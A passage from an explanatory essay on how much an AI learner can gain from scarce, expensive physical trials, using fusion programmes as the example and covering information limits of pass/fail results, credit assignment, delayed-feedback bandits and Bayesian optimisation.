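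This would probably affect a fusion programme more than a chemistry laboratory. Suppose an AI produced 1,000 plausible reactor designs a year and the programme could build one every four years. The programme would test one design in 4,000. If the AI were ten times faster, it would test one in 40,000.

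## How much a learner can gain from one test result

If a fusion programme can test only four devices in 20 years, it matters a lot how much an AI system learns from each one. The amount a learner improves per trial is called its sample efficiency. When a trial returns only a pass or a fail, there is a mathematical limit on how much any learner can learn from it, which depends on how likely the trial was to succeed.

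### The limit on a pass or a fail

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a trial succeeds with probability p, the verdict gives an average of H(p) bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

An outcome with probability q gives −log₂ q bits, so a surprising outcome gives more than an expected one. A trial's expected information is the average over success and failure, weighted by their probabilities. It is highest, at 1 bit, when the chance of success is 50%. When the chance is 1%, a success gives 6.6 bits, but about 99 trials in 100 fail and give only about 0.014 bits each, so the average is about 0.08 bits per trial.

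Picking one design out of a million equally plausible ones takes about 20 bits of information, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. A learner could find the design in 20 trials if each one ruled out half of the remaining designs. An engineer looking for a break in a long cable can halve the possibilities this way by testing the midpoint, then the midpoint of the bad half, and so on. Building one reactor and finding that it doesn't work rules out much less. At 0.08 bits per trial, 20 bits would take about 250 trials. Testing four devices can give at most 4 bits, enough to pick one design from 16.

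Real test results often give less information than H(p), because a good design can fail for unrelated reasons, such as a bad weld or a faulty valve. If half of all candidate designs are good but one result in ten is wrong for such reasons, each trial gives only about 0.53 bits about the design instead of 1. This kind of noise matters in fusion, where NIF's record shot was the second try at a design that had released much less energy the first time.

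The million designs were also a worst case. A learner can use its prior, meaning what it expects before the first trial, to rule out most of them without any test. An engineer, for example, would dismiss most of them immediately.

### When every trial fails

If each trial has a 1% chance of success, ten trials have only about a 10% chance of producing any success (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). The usual result is therefore ten failures, and a model can't learn anything from them with the kind of training that DeepSeek used.

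DeepSeek uses a policy-gradient method. For each attempt, the trainer works out which change to the model's parameters would make that attempt more likely, multiplies it by the attempt's advantage (its score relative to the rest of the group) and adds up the results. If every attempt in the group fails, every advantage is zero, and so is the sum. The model doesn't become less likely to produce the failed designs, because none of them scored below average.

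*I-SDPO* (2026), a paper on a variant of this training, gives the chance that all K attempts in a group fail as (1 − p)ᴷ, where p is each attempt's chance of success. If four fusion devices each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that all four fail is 96%.

Switching to a similar algorithm doesn't help. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a question with no correct attempt contributes nothing under any of the four methods the paper compares, including its own. A trainer could instead give every failure a negative score without comparing it to the group. This would move the model away from all ten failed designs, but it would provide very little guidance because there are so many other ways to fail.

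*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between a model's performance and the share of problems on which all of its attempts failed. This doesn't prove that losing the training signal from those problems lowers performance, because a weaker model would fail more often anyway.

The signal is strongest when about half the attempts succeed. A group of G attempts with k successes gives k(G − k) pairs of a success and a failure to compare, and this number is largest when k = G/2. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, used this to get more signal from hard mathematics problems. The trainer gave the model the start of a correct solution and kept adjusting how much it gave so that the model finished correctly about half the time. This help shrank to nothing towards the end of training. The smallest model's accuracy on new problems was 2.1 times what ordinary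 training achieved with the same amount of computing.

The engineering equivalent would be to give the system a nearly finished design and ask it to make the last few decisions. This could work well for pumps or gearboxes, where many finished designs can supply the earlier decisions, but nobody has a working fusion power plant to take them from.

### Showing that a machine is reliable

A machine that works once may still not be good enough to sell. Suppose a buyer wants 95% confidence that a machine works at least 99% of the time. If its true reliability was 99% or lower, its chance of passing n tests in a row would be at most 0.99ⁿ. The buyer needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

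n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07

So it takes 299 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the total rises to 473. Showing 99.9% reliability instead would take 2,995 tests without a failure.

A machine has to be much more than 99% reliable to have a good chance of proving 99% reliability by passing 299 tests in a row. A machine that is exactly 99% reliable has only a 5% chance of passing them all, and one that is 99.9% reliable would still fail at least once about a quarter of the time.

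At two dozen attempts a year, NIF would need more than 12 years to make 299 attempts, while DIII-D could fire 299 shots in 50 to 75 hours of operation. But the calculation assumes independent tests under the conditions of real use, so 299 short shots would be weak evidence about a power plant that has to run for months.

Testing a reliable machine is slow for the same reason as searching for a rare success: most results are expected, so the learner gains little from each one. The average information from a pass/fail test, H(p), is the same when the chance of passing is 99% as when it is 1%.

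### Are a few bits enough?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that the shortage of information is a serious problem for reinforcement learning, which trains language models by reward. Language models first learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Each token gives the model up to 16 bits of information early in training and perhaps 3 bits later, when most tokens are easier to guess. A model learning from verdicts may write more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it gets a single bit, and on long software tasks it might write a million. Ord concludes that switching to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

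He notes that these are upper limits, and that a bit of information about success may be worth more than a bit about the wording of an internet comment. He guesses that reinforcement learning can still produce great skill at a narrow task, but that this skill won't spread to other tasks as it did with pretraining. For example, one DeepMind system was superhuman at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe. If he's right, the shortage of physical experiments would hinder an AI meant for general engineering more than one built to control a single tokamak.

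Ord's million-fold figure doesn't carry over to engineering, because he calculates it per unit of computing, while engineers are short of trials. Writing 100 million tokens of calculations about a $2 billion device would add little to its cost. His figure of one bit per verdict still applies. Ord quotes the technologist Steve Newman's point that a model training on month-long projects would get one bit a month. If each trial were a fusion device that took five years, the model would wait five years for each bit.

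Technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel added the success rate to the argument. If a learner gives the right answer a probability of p, seeing that answer provides −log₂ p bits, so it learns more when p is lower. At a probability of one in 100,000, it gets 16.6 bits. A learner that finds out only whether its own guess was right gets an average of 0.0002 bits at the same success rate. In Patel's example, someone completing the sentence "The sky is" could either read the word "blue" or guess words one at a time, hearing that "halcyon" is wrong, then that "serendipity" is wrong, and so on.

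Patel also argues that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes roughly the same amount of computing. Going from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 would take about as much computing as going from one in 1,000 to one in 100. A beginner would therefore spend most of its training at success rates where it learns almost nothing from each test result.

In July 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who had at first agreed with Ord, replied that the argument doesn't match how well the training works in practice. Models often go from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly within hundreds or thousands of updates, and sometimes improve noticeably within ten. Millidge's explanation is that most of the bits in pretraining are about predicting text, which is only loosely related to solving a problem, while a verdict is directly about solving it. If the pretrained model is already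 close to being able to do the task, it needs only a small change in the right direction, and a few relevant bits can be enough to find it.

An experiment in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) fits this explanation well. They trained a model with about seven billion parameters on school mathematics problems, adjusting only 13 numbers (26 bytes). Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, while training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it only to 83%. However, the model's pretraining data may have included similar problems, and models from a different family needed larger changes.

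But a small change can still take many trials to learn. The paper's settings imply about 90,000 scored attempts in training (7,500 problems, four attempts each, three passes), which is more than 400 for each of the 208 bits in the 26-byte change. A fusion programme would need a learner that could find the right 208 bits in far fewer trials, and Millidge's argument is no reason to think that one exists.

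Millidge concedes that reinforcement learning provides too few bits to teach a model something like language from scratch, and he agrees with Patel that the model has to succeed fairly often before the training can work. He thinks this is why companies now train models on examples of the kind of work they want before rewarding results. He also agrees that models improve mostly on the tasks they were rewarded for.

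Millidge's reply therefore depends on how close the pretrained model already is to a good design. A model trained on thousands of documents about pumps may well be close to designing a good one. Nobody knows how close a pretrained model is to designing a working fusion power plant, and the only way to be sure is to build what it designs. Millidge also assumes that the test result contains no noise and measures exactly what the trainers want. Both assumptions are safer when the test checks a mathematics answer than when it checks a machine with 10,000 welds.

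### What the sensors record

All the numbers so far assume the learner gets only the pass-or-fail verdict. A physical trial also produces telemetry, the sensor record of what happened. Suppose a rocket engine has 500 sensors, each taking 1,000 readings a second at 12 bits per reading. A one-minute test would record 360 million bits, along with one bit for whether the engine passed.

Most of those 360 million bits are repetitive or unrelated to the design, but a learner can gain more from a few useful ones than from the verdict. A pressure reading accurate to 1% of its range can give up to 6.6 bits. Four such readings could give more than the 20 bits needed to pick one design out of a million, if they were independent and relevant to the choice.

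Measurements can also replace some repeated reliability tests. If a tank has to hold 100 atmospheres, a test that only shows it survives 100 counts as one of the 299 passes needed. A test that shows it bursts at 300 atmospheres is much better evidence, as long as the engineers have a good idea of how much tanks vary.

Most training by reward throws all of this away, because the reward is a single number. Suppose one engine fails because a seal cracked and another because a pump stalled. Both score 0, so the learner can't tell the two failures apart from the reward alone. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the reward as something calculated from the learner's actions and observations, so the learner can also use the observations for other purposes. In *sft v rl* (2025), a summary of an online debate about these limits, the researcher Susan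 Zhang points out that the one-bit limit comes from giving each attempt a single pass or fail, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The simplest improvement is to use a finer score. If the reward is the power a generator produces, four generators that all fall short of the target will still get different scores, and the model can again learn from the differences. Ord doubts that a model could learn more than a few useful bits from such a number, however many decimal places it has.

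A bigger improvement is to show the model what went wrong. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) does this with programming problems. The model writes a program, which is run and returns an error message, such as a division by zero on line 73. The same model is then given the error message and recalculates how likely it would be to write each piece of its original program. The probability drops for pieces that look like mistakes in light of the message. The model is then trained to match these new probabilities even when it doesn't have the message, so that it avoids the mistake next time.

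The trained model solved 48.8% of the problems, compared with 41.2% for a strong version of DeepSeek's method, and it matched that method's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. The model could also learn before its first success. On very hard problems, which the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, it found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated guessing.

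Two details make the result less encouraging for engineering. First, the method helped large models much more than small ones, and it did worse than ordinary training on one of the smallest, presumably because a weak model can't work out what an error message implies. Second, the method worked best when the model had an earlier successful attempt to learn from as well as the error output, and a team building the first machine of its kind has plenty of error output but no successful attempt. The model solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 39.9% after training with only the error output, and 48.3% after training with both.

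Two other methods learn from written feedback. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has the model revise its answer after criticism, then trains it to give the revised answer on the first try. *GEPA* (2025) rewrites the model's instructions based on what went wrong, without changing its parameters. It beat reinforcement learning that used 24,000 attempts while needing up to 35 times fewer, which would be about 700.

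Telemetry is harder to use than an error message. An error message identifies the line where the program stopped, but a pressure sensor only shows that the pressure fell. An engineer still has to work out why, and which of several thousand earlier decisions was responsible. Sensors can also break in the explosion they were supposed to record. Even so, a learner that ignores the telemetry from a $2 billion trial and uses only the pass-or-fail result wastes most of what the programme paid for.

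### How many trials learners have needed

The counts below come from systems that learned well enough for their developers to publish the results. Each project may have used more than it needed.

| Task | Trials | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Board games, AlphaZero (2017) | About 40 million games | None beyond the rules |
| StarCraft II, AlphaStar (2019) | About 13,300 years of play | Imitation of about 18 years of human games |
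| Grasping objects, QT-Opt robot arms (2018) | About 580,000 grasps | A crude scripted routine |
| Fitting computer parts and similar jobs, HIL-SERL robot arms (2024) | 1 to 2.5 hours of practice per task | Human demonstrations and corrections |
| Mathematics and code, DeepSeek (2025) | 5.3 million attempts | Pretrained language model |
| MATH competition problems (2025) | About 320,000 attempts | Pretrained language model |
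| School mathematics, 13 parameters (2026) | About 90,000 attempts | Pretrained language model |
| Rewriting instructions from feedback (2025) | As few as about 700 attempts | Pretrained language model |

The two game-playing counts are from *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* and the discussion below it, and the 320,000 is from Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. The game and robot results are old, but they show how much data learning takes without pretraining. Game-playing systems could collect that much because their simulators are so fast. In *Actively learning costly reward functions for reinforcement learning*, Eberhard, Metni and colleagues (2024) compared simulators and found that the fastest could process a billion steps a second. Their own simulation of the airflow around a wing took about ten minutes on one processor core to produce a single reward.

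The robot arms are the closest example in the table to engineering because they learned from physical trials. If each attempt took 15 seconds, HIL-SERL would have made 240 to 600 attempts per task. That is far fewer than 580,000, although the tasks were different and people helped. It is still far more than four, and a robot arm can pick up a computer part it has dropped and try again.

People seem to learn from much less data than AI models do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words' worth of language before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if 16 years of everyday experience are added, Patel estimates that the teenager has used 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed. Larger models learn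 more from the same data, but he calculates that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less. His calculation uses a formula for predicting text, so it may not hold for learning from trials.

*dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that comparisons of how much data people and deep learning systems need are mostly unfair, because a teenager has already learned a great deal before the first driving lesson. It cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues removed the familiar visual cues from a simple video game. People took more than 20 minutes to finish the altered game, compared with under two minutes for the original.

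Steven Byrnes, replying to the essay, accepted that the teenager has a head start but didn't think it explained the gap. He argued that if existing methods could learn to drive in 30 hours after 18 years of varied experience, someone would have built a self-driving car that way, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo did. The essay's author disagreed, and gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of real driving. Two years of nonstop driving is still roughly 900 times the teenager's 20 hours.

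## Tracing a late result back to the decisions that caused it

Suppose a fusion device takes five years to design and build, then produces half its target power. Its engineers made thousands of decisions in those years, and the power reading doesn't show which ones were wrong. Credit assignment is the researchers' term for working that out. A learner that does it badly will reject good decisions because they were part of a machine that underperformed.

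A result can be late because it arrives after a long wait or because it arrives after many decisions. Researchers call the number of decisions the horizon. Testing whether an alloy survives five years of neutron exposure involves a long wait but a horizon of one, because someone picks the alloy and then waits. A hard mathematics problem has a long horizon but a short wait. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts DeepSeek's model at about 23,000 tokens per competition problem. A program can mark the answer immediately.

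A fusion device takes a long time to build, which limits how many trials fit into a programme. Each result also follows a long series of decisions, which makes it harder to learn from. Faster construction would shorten the wait but would not reduce the number of decisions that could have affected the result.

### One score for every decision

The basic policy-gradient estimator, which underlies DeepSeek's method, computes this for each rollout:

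g = (R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

(R − b) is the rollout's advantage before scaling, which is its final result R minus a baseline b, such as the group's average. The sum runs over all T decisions. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave action aₜ in situation sₜ, and ∇ log π is the change to the policy's parameters that would make the action more likely.

The noise arises because (R − b) is the same for every decision in the rollout, so the update for any one decision also reflects the effects of all the others. If a machine beats the average, the update makes all of its decisions more likely, including the mistakes. The trainer can correct a mistake only because, over many rollouts, machines that contain it do slightly worse on average.

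Suppose a design consists of 1,000 independent decisions. Each is good (+1) or bad (−1) with equal probability, and the machine's performance is the sum. The sum has a standard deviation of √1000, or about 32, so the correlation between performance and any single decision is 1/√1000, or about 0.03. In n trials, a decision with no effect would typically show a correlation of about 1/√n by chance. The real correlation therefore equals the noise after about 1,000 trials and reaches two standard errors, a common minimum for taking a result seriously, after about 4,000. Even then, the learner would get about 23 of the 1,000 decisions backwards.

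Those numbers apply when each trial returns an exact performance score. If trials returned only pass or fail and half of all designs passed, matching the noise would take about 1,600 trials. If only 1% passed, it would take about 14,000.

A learner can still improve without being sure about every decision. After four trials with exact scores, it would guess right on about 52.5% of the decisions. A design built from those guesses would score about 1.6 standard deviations above average, while copying the best of the four trials would score about 1.0 above. Both are far below the best possible design, which is 32 standard deviations above average.

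Decisions in a real machine don't all matter equally. If one decision had a correlation of 0.5 with the result, 16 trials would be enough to put that correlation two standard errors from zero. But about 45 of the other 999 decisions would show a correlation at least that strong by chance, so the learner would still need other information to pick out the right one.

The problem is worse in the many machines where a single bad step ruins the whole result. *h1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason over longer chains, shows that for long chains the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the number of attempts times the chance that the whole chain succeeds. If each of 100 steps goes right 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 0.6% of the time. Doubling the chain to 200 steps would require about 170 times as many attempts to get the same signal-to-noise ratio.

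Varying the policy's parameters once per rollout, instead of varying each action, can avoid some of this noise. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the variance of the policy gradient grows almost in proportion to the number of actions, while the equivalent term in this method doesn't grow. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) applies the idea to language models, but notes that long tasks can still get harder because useful results become rarer. The method also needs many rollouts to compare sets of parameters, so it doesn't solve the problem for a programme with four devices.

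### Predicting the result along the way

A value function, V(s), predicts the final result from the situation s. If there are no rewards before the end, the credit for a decision is the change in the prediction:

credit = V(after) − V(before)

Suppose the device's predicted chance of working rises from 40% to 55% when the engineers choose a magnet design. The design gets a credit of +0.15, even if a bad weld ruins the device three years later. If the predictions are accurate, this method removes most of the noise that other decisions would add to the credit.

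Temporal-difference learning trains a value function by moving each prediction towards the one that follows it. The learner can therefore start correcting early predictions before the final result arrives, as long as the later predictions are already good. If they aren't, it has to pass information about the final result back one step at a time. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed to remove the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The learner can reuse old trials for these updates instead of needing a new machine for each one, but reuse adds no new experimental data.

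Value functions also assume that the description of the situation contains everything that affects the outcome. If the records leave out chlorine residues on a cooling pipe, V will give the same prediction for a sound pipe and one about to crack.

Trainers often reduce noise by discounting, which gives a decision less credit for results that come many steps later. With a discount of 1% per step, a decision made 1,000 steps before the end would get 0.004% of the credit. This is fine for a video game in which a move matters for a few seconds, but in a tokamak, the choice of magnet is one of the earliest decisions and affects nearly everything after it.

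### Redistributing the reward

RUDDER, a method from Arjona-Medina and colleagues, trains a neural network on completed attempts to predict the final result from the whole sequence of situations and actions, which avoids passing predictions back step by step. The network makes a new prediction after each step, and the step's reward is the change in the prediction. A correction at the end makes the rewards add up to the real result, so the best policy stays the same even if the rewards are poorly distributed among the steps. Poorly distributed rewards can still slow learning by rewarding steps that had no effect.

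In one test, the learner had to defuse a bomb and then run away, although running away at once brought small rewards sooner. RUDDER learned this faster than every method it was compared with, and its advantage grew as the delay before the reward got longer. Across 52 Atari games, adding RUDDER to a standard method sped up learning on 32 and slowed it on 20, and the clearest gains were on games with long delays.

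RUDDER needs enough completed attempts to learn which steps predict success. The Atari learners trained on 200 million frames per game. Four fusion devices would give the network only four results for estimating the effects of 1,000 decisions. Infinitely many explanations would fit those results perfectly, much as four equations with 1,000 unknowns can have infinitely many solutions.

Newer methods use the language model itself to divide the credit. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) revises the estimated value of each step once the outcome is known. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a score for the whole attempt with scores for individual steps, weighting them partly by how unlikely the model's own response was. Its tests were simulated household tasks and online shopping, where another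 attempt costs very little.

Better credit assignment can make training much more efficient, but not nearly enough to make up for having only four trials. SPRO, a method in Zhang's survey, measures how much worse a mathematics solution gets when one step is removed. It reportedly trains 3.4 times as efficiently as DeepSeek's method. If a similar gain were possible in the example with 1,000 decisions, it would cut the 4,000 trials to about 1,200.

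### Replaying the alternatives

The most direct way to measure a decision's effect is to return to the moment before it, choose something else and see what happens. VinePPO, another method in the survey, does this with text by having the model finish the same partial solution several times and using the share of correct answers as the value of that point. Eight continuations from each of 1,000 points would require 8,000 extra attempts, which is a feasible amount of computation for short mathematics answers.

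Zhang shows that such a comparison gives an unbiased estimate if both branches start from the same restored state and continue under the same rules. A log of what happened isn't enough. Suppose a workshop uses one welding method on humid days and another on dry days without recording the humidity, and every weld passes. Nobody tried swapping the methods, so the records can't show whether that would have helped or done harm. Zhang proves that in cases like this, no analysis of the log can determine even whether an action's effect was positive or negative.

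Once a team has built a tokamak, it can't go back and choose different magnets to see how the result changes. It can replay the choice in a simulator or a learned model, but any credit it then assigns to the choice reflects the choice's effect in the model. Zhang classes such estimates as proxies until someone has checked them against real interventions.

Operating an existing machine is much closer to the ideal. DIII-D's operators can change one setting and repeat a shot in about 15 minutes. They would still need to know how much two supposedly identical shots differ, and Zhang recommends measuring this by repeating the same branch. At NIF, a repeat of one design released far more energy than the first try. Anyone comparing a single pair of shots there could easily have credited a design change with an improvement that came from the manufacturing.

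### Waiting for results while running more trials

If the horizon is short and the only problem is the wait, delay harms learning much less than most people would expect. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) studied learners that repeatedly choose among a fixed set of options without waiting for earlier results. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after slot machines, and measure performance by regret, the total reward lost by not using the best option from the start.

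When each option's results follow a fixed probability distribution, the delay only adds a term to the regret:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σᵢ Δᵢ Gᵢ

Δᵢ is how much worse option i is than the best one, and Gᵢ is the expected maximum number of results outstanding for that option. The method stores incoming results in a separate queue for each option. An ordinary learning algorithm takes results from these queues as if there were no delay. When the queue it needs is empty, the system keeps testing that option until a result arrives.

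Suppose a factory is choosing between two seals, one of which survives 10 percentage points more often, and the factory never waits on more than 100 results at once. The delay would cause at most 10 extra failed seals, whether the factory tested 1,000 seals or a million. Delay does more harm if the options' performance can change arbitrarily over time, because it then multiplies the regret (the losses beyond those of the best single option) instead of adding to it. For a typical algorithm, 99 outstanding results would make the bound on regret ten times as large.

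Learning in a few large rounds also works surprisingly well. In *Batched bandit problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) considered two medical treatments and a fixed number of patients divided into rounds. Their method tries both treatments equally in each round until one is clearly better, then commits to that one. If neither is clearly better by the last round, everyone in that round gets the treatment with the higher average result so far.

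The table shows how the worst-case regret grows with T, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Rounds | Growth of the regret | With 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 464 |
| 3 | T^(4/7) | 193 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | 136 |
| 5 | T^(16/31) | 116 |
| One per patient | T^(1/2) | 100 |

Going from two rounds to five removes almost all of the disadvantage. Perchet and colleagues give the example of a health study that measures each result after six months. Their method would take 1.5 years. A standard algorithm might need 56 rounds, which would take 28 years.

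An AI system can wait a month for results if thousands arrive together, which is good news for chip designers and for automated laboratories like Ginkgo's.

Large devices don't meet that condition. If a programme started a six-year fusion device every year for 20 years, the delay would affect six of the 15 devices it finished, or 40%. With four devices in two rounds, the formula gives a first round of two or three, enough to try each of two options once. But by the usual statistical standards, telling a 60% success rate from a 50% one takes nearly 400 trials of each option.

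The bandit results also assume that the learner can choose the same option again. A fusion programme would normally change the design after each device, so it would need to know how a result for one design applies to the next. Regret is not quite the right measure either, because a programme might accept several failed prototypes if the last one worked.

### Are step-by-step scores really better?

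Scoring every step avoids the difficulty of dividing up a final result, but *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that the advantage is smaller than many researchers had assumed. The paper compares learning from two sets of records of past attempts, one with the true score for every step and the other with only a total for each attempt. Under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the possible decisions, learning from totals is no harder statistically, "up to polynomial factors in horizon" (the number of steps in an attempt).

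The proof uses a simple procedure. The learner looks for a rule that assigns a score to each step so that the scores add up to the recorded totals as closely as possible. It then fills in the missing step scores and trains as if they had been there all along. The rule may be wrong about individual steps, but the theorem limits how wrong it can be about the average performance of a new policy. Up to a constant,

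error ≤ H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(M/δ) / n)

H is the horizon, n is the number of recorded attempts, M is the number of candidate scoring rules, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, of how often the new policy would take the action in that situation to how often the policy that produced the data took it.

If the new policy would choose a certain magnet in half of its designs and the old one chose it in 1%, C is at least 50. If the old policy never chose that magnet, C is infinite and the guarantee no longer limits the error. This is a serious problem for fusion, where engineers want an AI to propose designs unlike the existing ones. C depends on the policy that produced the data, not on which designs the team happened to build. But four machines can show only a tiny part of what even a very varied policy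 might have produced, and a small n makes the error bound useless whatever the value of C.

Coverage gets worse if the description of each situation includes the whole history of the project, as it does when a language model's input includes everything it has written so far. Two projects then count as the same situation only if every earlier decision was the same. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 20 decisions, it is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely to make the whole sequence.

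The polynomial factors matter too. Rearranging the bound gives the number of attempts that is enough for an error of ε:

n ≈ H³ × C × ln(M/δ) / ε²

For a short project with ten decisions, good coverage (C = 2), a million candidate rules, a 5% chance of failure and an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula gives about 3.4 million attempts, leaving out the unknown constant. This is an upper limit, and a good learner might need far fewer. But the limit grows with H³, which is 1,000 for ten decisions and a billion for 1,000 decisions. Theorists reasonably treat that growth as mild because they feared it would be exponential, but the limit is still far too high to reassure a programme with four devices.

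Jia and colleagues acknowledge these factors and leave open whether better analysis could remove them. In a follow-up, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study learners that choose their own attempts and also get a bound that grows with H³. They estimate that, with good coverage, learning from totals takes only about H times as many attempts as learning from step scores. They also construct two-step problems where the number of attempts needed grows roughly with the square of the number of unknown quantities if the learner sees both step scores, but exponentially if it sees only the total.

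The theorem therefore gives good reason to doubt that training on outcomes is inherently worse than training on scored steps when data is plentiful. It gives much less support to training an AI engineer on outcomes, because it compares the two methods on the same number of attempts. In engineering, a reviewer can score the steps of a thousand designs that are never built, but each true outcome requires building a machine.

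### Finding the cause of a single failure

Engineers regularly trace one failure to one part, even though the arithmetic above makes this look impossible. On 28 June 2015, a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket carrying cargo to the International Space Station broke up a little over two minutes after launch. By 20 July, the company had identified a probable cause, a steel strut that snapped inside the upper stage's liquid oxygen tank, releasing a bottle of high-pressure helium and bursting the tank.

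The investigators had more than 3,000 channels of telemetry, but only 0.893 seconds passed between the first sign of trouble and the loss of data. They lined up the channels to the millisecond to work out the order of events. According to Elon Musk, they also located the break by comparing when its vibrations reached different sensors, much as seismologists locate an earthquake. The physics of a pressurised tank ruled out most other explanations.

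SpaceX then tested thousands of struts and found a few that broke far below their certified load of 10,000 pounds of force. The company concluded that the strut on the rocket had failed at about 2,000 pounds. Testing struts let it cheaply reproduce the relevant part of a launch it couldn't repeat.

A policy gradient could not have identified the strut as the cause. All 18 earlier Falcon 9s had used the same kind of strut and flown without breaking up, so the choice of strut had never varied and could not correlate with the outcome. An action that the policy takes with certainty contributes zero to the gradient estimate, because its probability can't increase. The learner would instead have adjusted whatever happened to be different about the 19th flight.

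The investigators succeeded because they knew how the rocket was supposed to work and could use that knowledge to interpret the sensor record. An AI system with enough knowledge of physics could in principle do the same, and then learn from the explanation rather than from the fact that the rocket failed. It would also need good records. NASA's independent review of the accident criticised the telemetry design because buffering in the flight computer could lose much of the data from a failure.

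Finding the broken part also didn't show which decision was to blame. SpaceX attributed the failure to a defect in the strut's material. NASA's Launch Services Program didn't settle on a single cause, and thought manufacturing damage or incorrect installation could also explain it. The independent review, summarised publicly in 2018, called it a design error to use an industrial-grade part there without adequate testing, and with less than the fourfold safety margin its manufacturer recommended. The disagreement mattered less for the next flight, because SpaceX stopped using those struts. But it matters a great deal for training an AI, because the system would learn to distrust a supplier from the first account, to supervise assembly more closely from the second, and to choose and test parts differently from the third.

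An investigation also explains only the failure that happened. The Falcon 9 returned to flight successfully in December 2015, but in September 2016 another exploded on the launch pad during fuelling. Investigators again traced the failure to the helium system inside the upper stage's oxygen tank, but this time they blamed oxygen trapped between a helium bottle's liner and its outer wrapping.

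## Choosing the most informative tests

Engineers can learn more from a trial by choosing it carefully. Bayesian optimisation is a standard way to do this when trials are expensive. It picks the next trial using a statistical model of how each possible setting would perform, then updates the model with the result.

### How Bayesian optimisation works

The model is usually a Gaussian process. For every untested setting x, it gives a predicted result μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which is the standard deviation of the prediction. It calculates both from the trials so far, assuming that similar settings give similar results. A function called the kernel specifies how quickly the similarity between results decreases as settings get further apart.

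An acquisition function then scores each setting, and the highest score becomes the next trial. A common one is

score(x) = μ(x) + ασ(x)

A setting can score well because the model predicts a good result there or because that prediction is very uncertain. The number α controls how much the uncertainty counts. If α is zero, the search tends to stay close to its best result so far, and if α is very large, it picks the settings where the predictions are least certain.

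Suppose a tokamak's operators can aim a heating beam at any of five positions in a row, and they want the plasma to stay stable for as long as possible. Before testing, they expect 3 seconds at every position, with a standard deviation of 1 second. The correlation between two positions halves with each step between them, and the measurements contain no noise. After one trial with result y, the prediction for a position d steps away is

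μ = 3 + 0.5ᵈ × (y − 3)

σ = √(1 − 0.25ᵈ)

The first trial, at position 1, gives 4 seconds. The prediction for position 2 is then 3.5 seconds with an uncertainty of 0.87, so with α = 2 its score is 5.23. The table shows the scores after each of the first three trials.

| Position | After position 1 gives 4.0 s | After position 2 gives 2.5 s | After position 5 gives 4.8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
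| 2 | 5.23 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 5.19 | 4.48 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 5.11 | 4.81 | 5.45 |
| 5 | 5.06 | 4.92 | 4.80 |
| Next trial | Position 2 | Position 5 | Position 4 |

The poor result at position 2 lowers the predictions around it, so the search jumps to the far end of the row. The good result there sends it to position 4 next. (The last column takes a slightly longer calculation, because positions 3 and 4 now have tested positions on both sides.)

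Unlike the training that DeepSeek used, Bayesian optimisation can learn from failures before its first success. It also uses every past result to choose each new test, which is practical when there are only tens or hundreds of results.

The method is also useful for slow simulations. *Steady state, core, operational optimization of an ARC-like tokamak via plasma composition* (2026) applies it to a simulated power plant because each simulation takes about 100 processor-hours.

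### Why it needs few settings

Suppose the operators had nine settings to choose instead of one, and the correlation halved with each step in any of them. A trial's correlation with a setting one step away in all nine would be only 0.002, so its result would hardly change the prediction there. With ten possible values each, three settings have 1,000 combinations and nine have a billion. The optimiser doesn't need to test them all, and it can do much better if only two or three settings matter, though it may need many trials to find out which ones.

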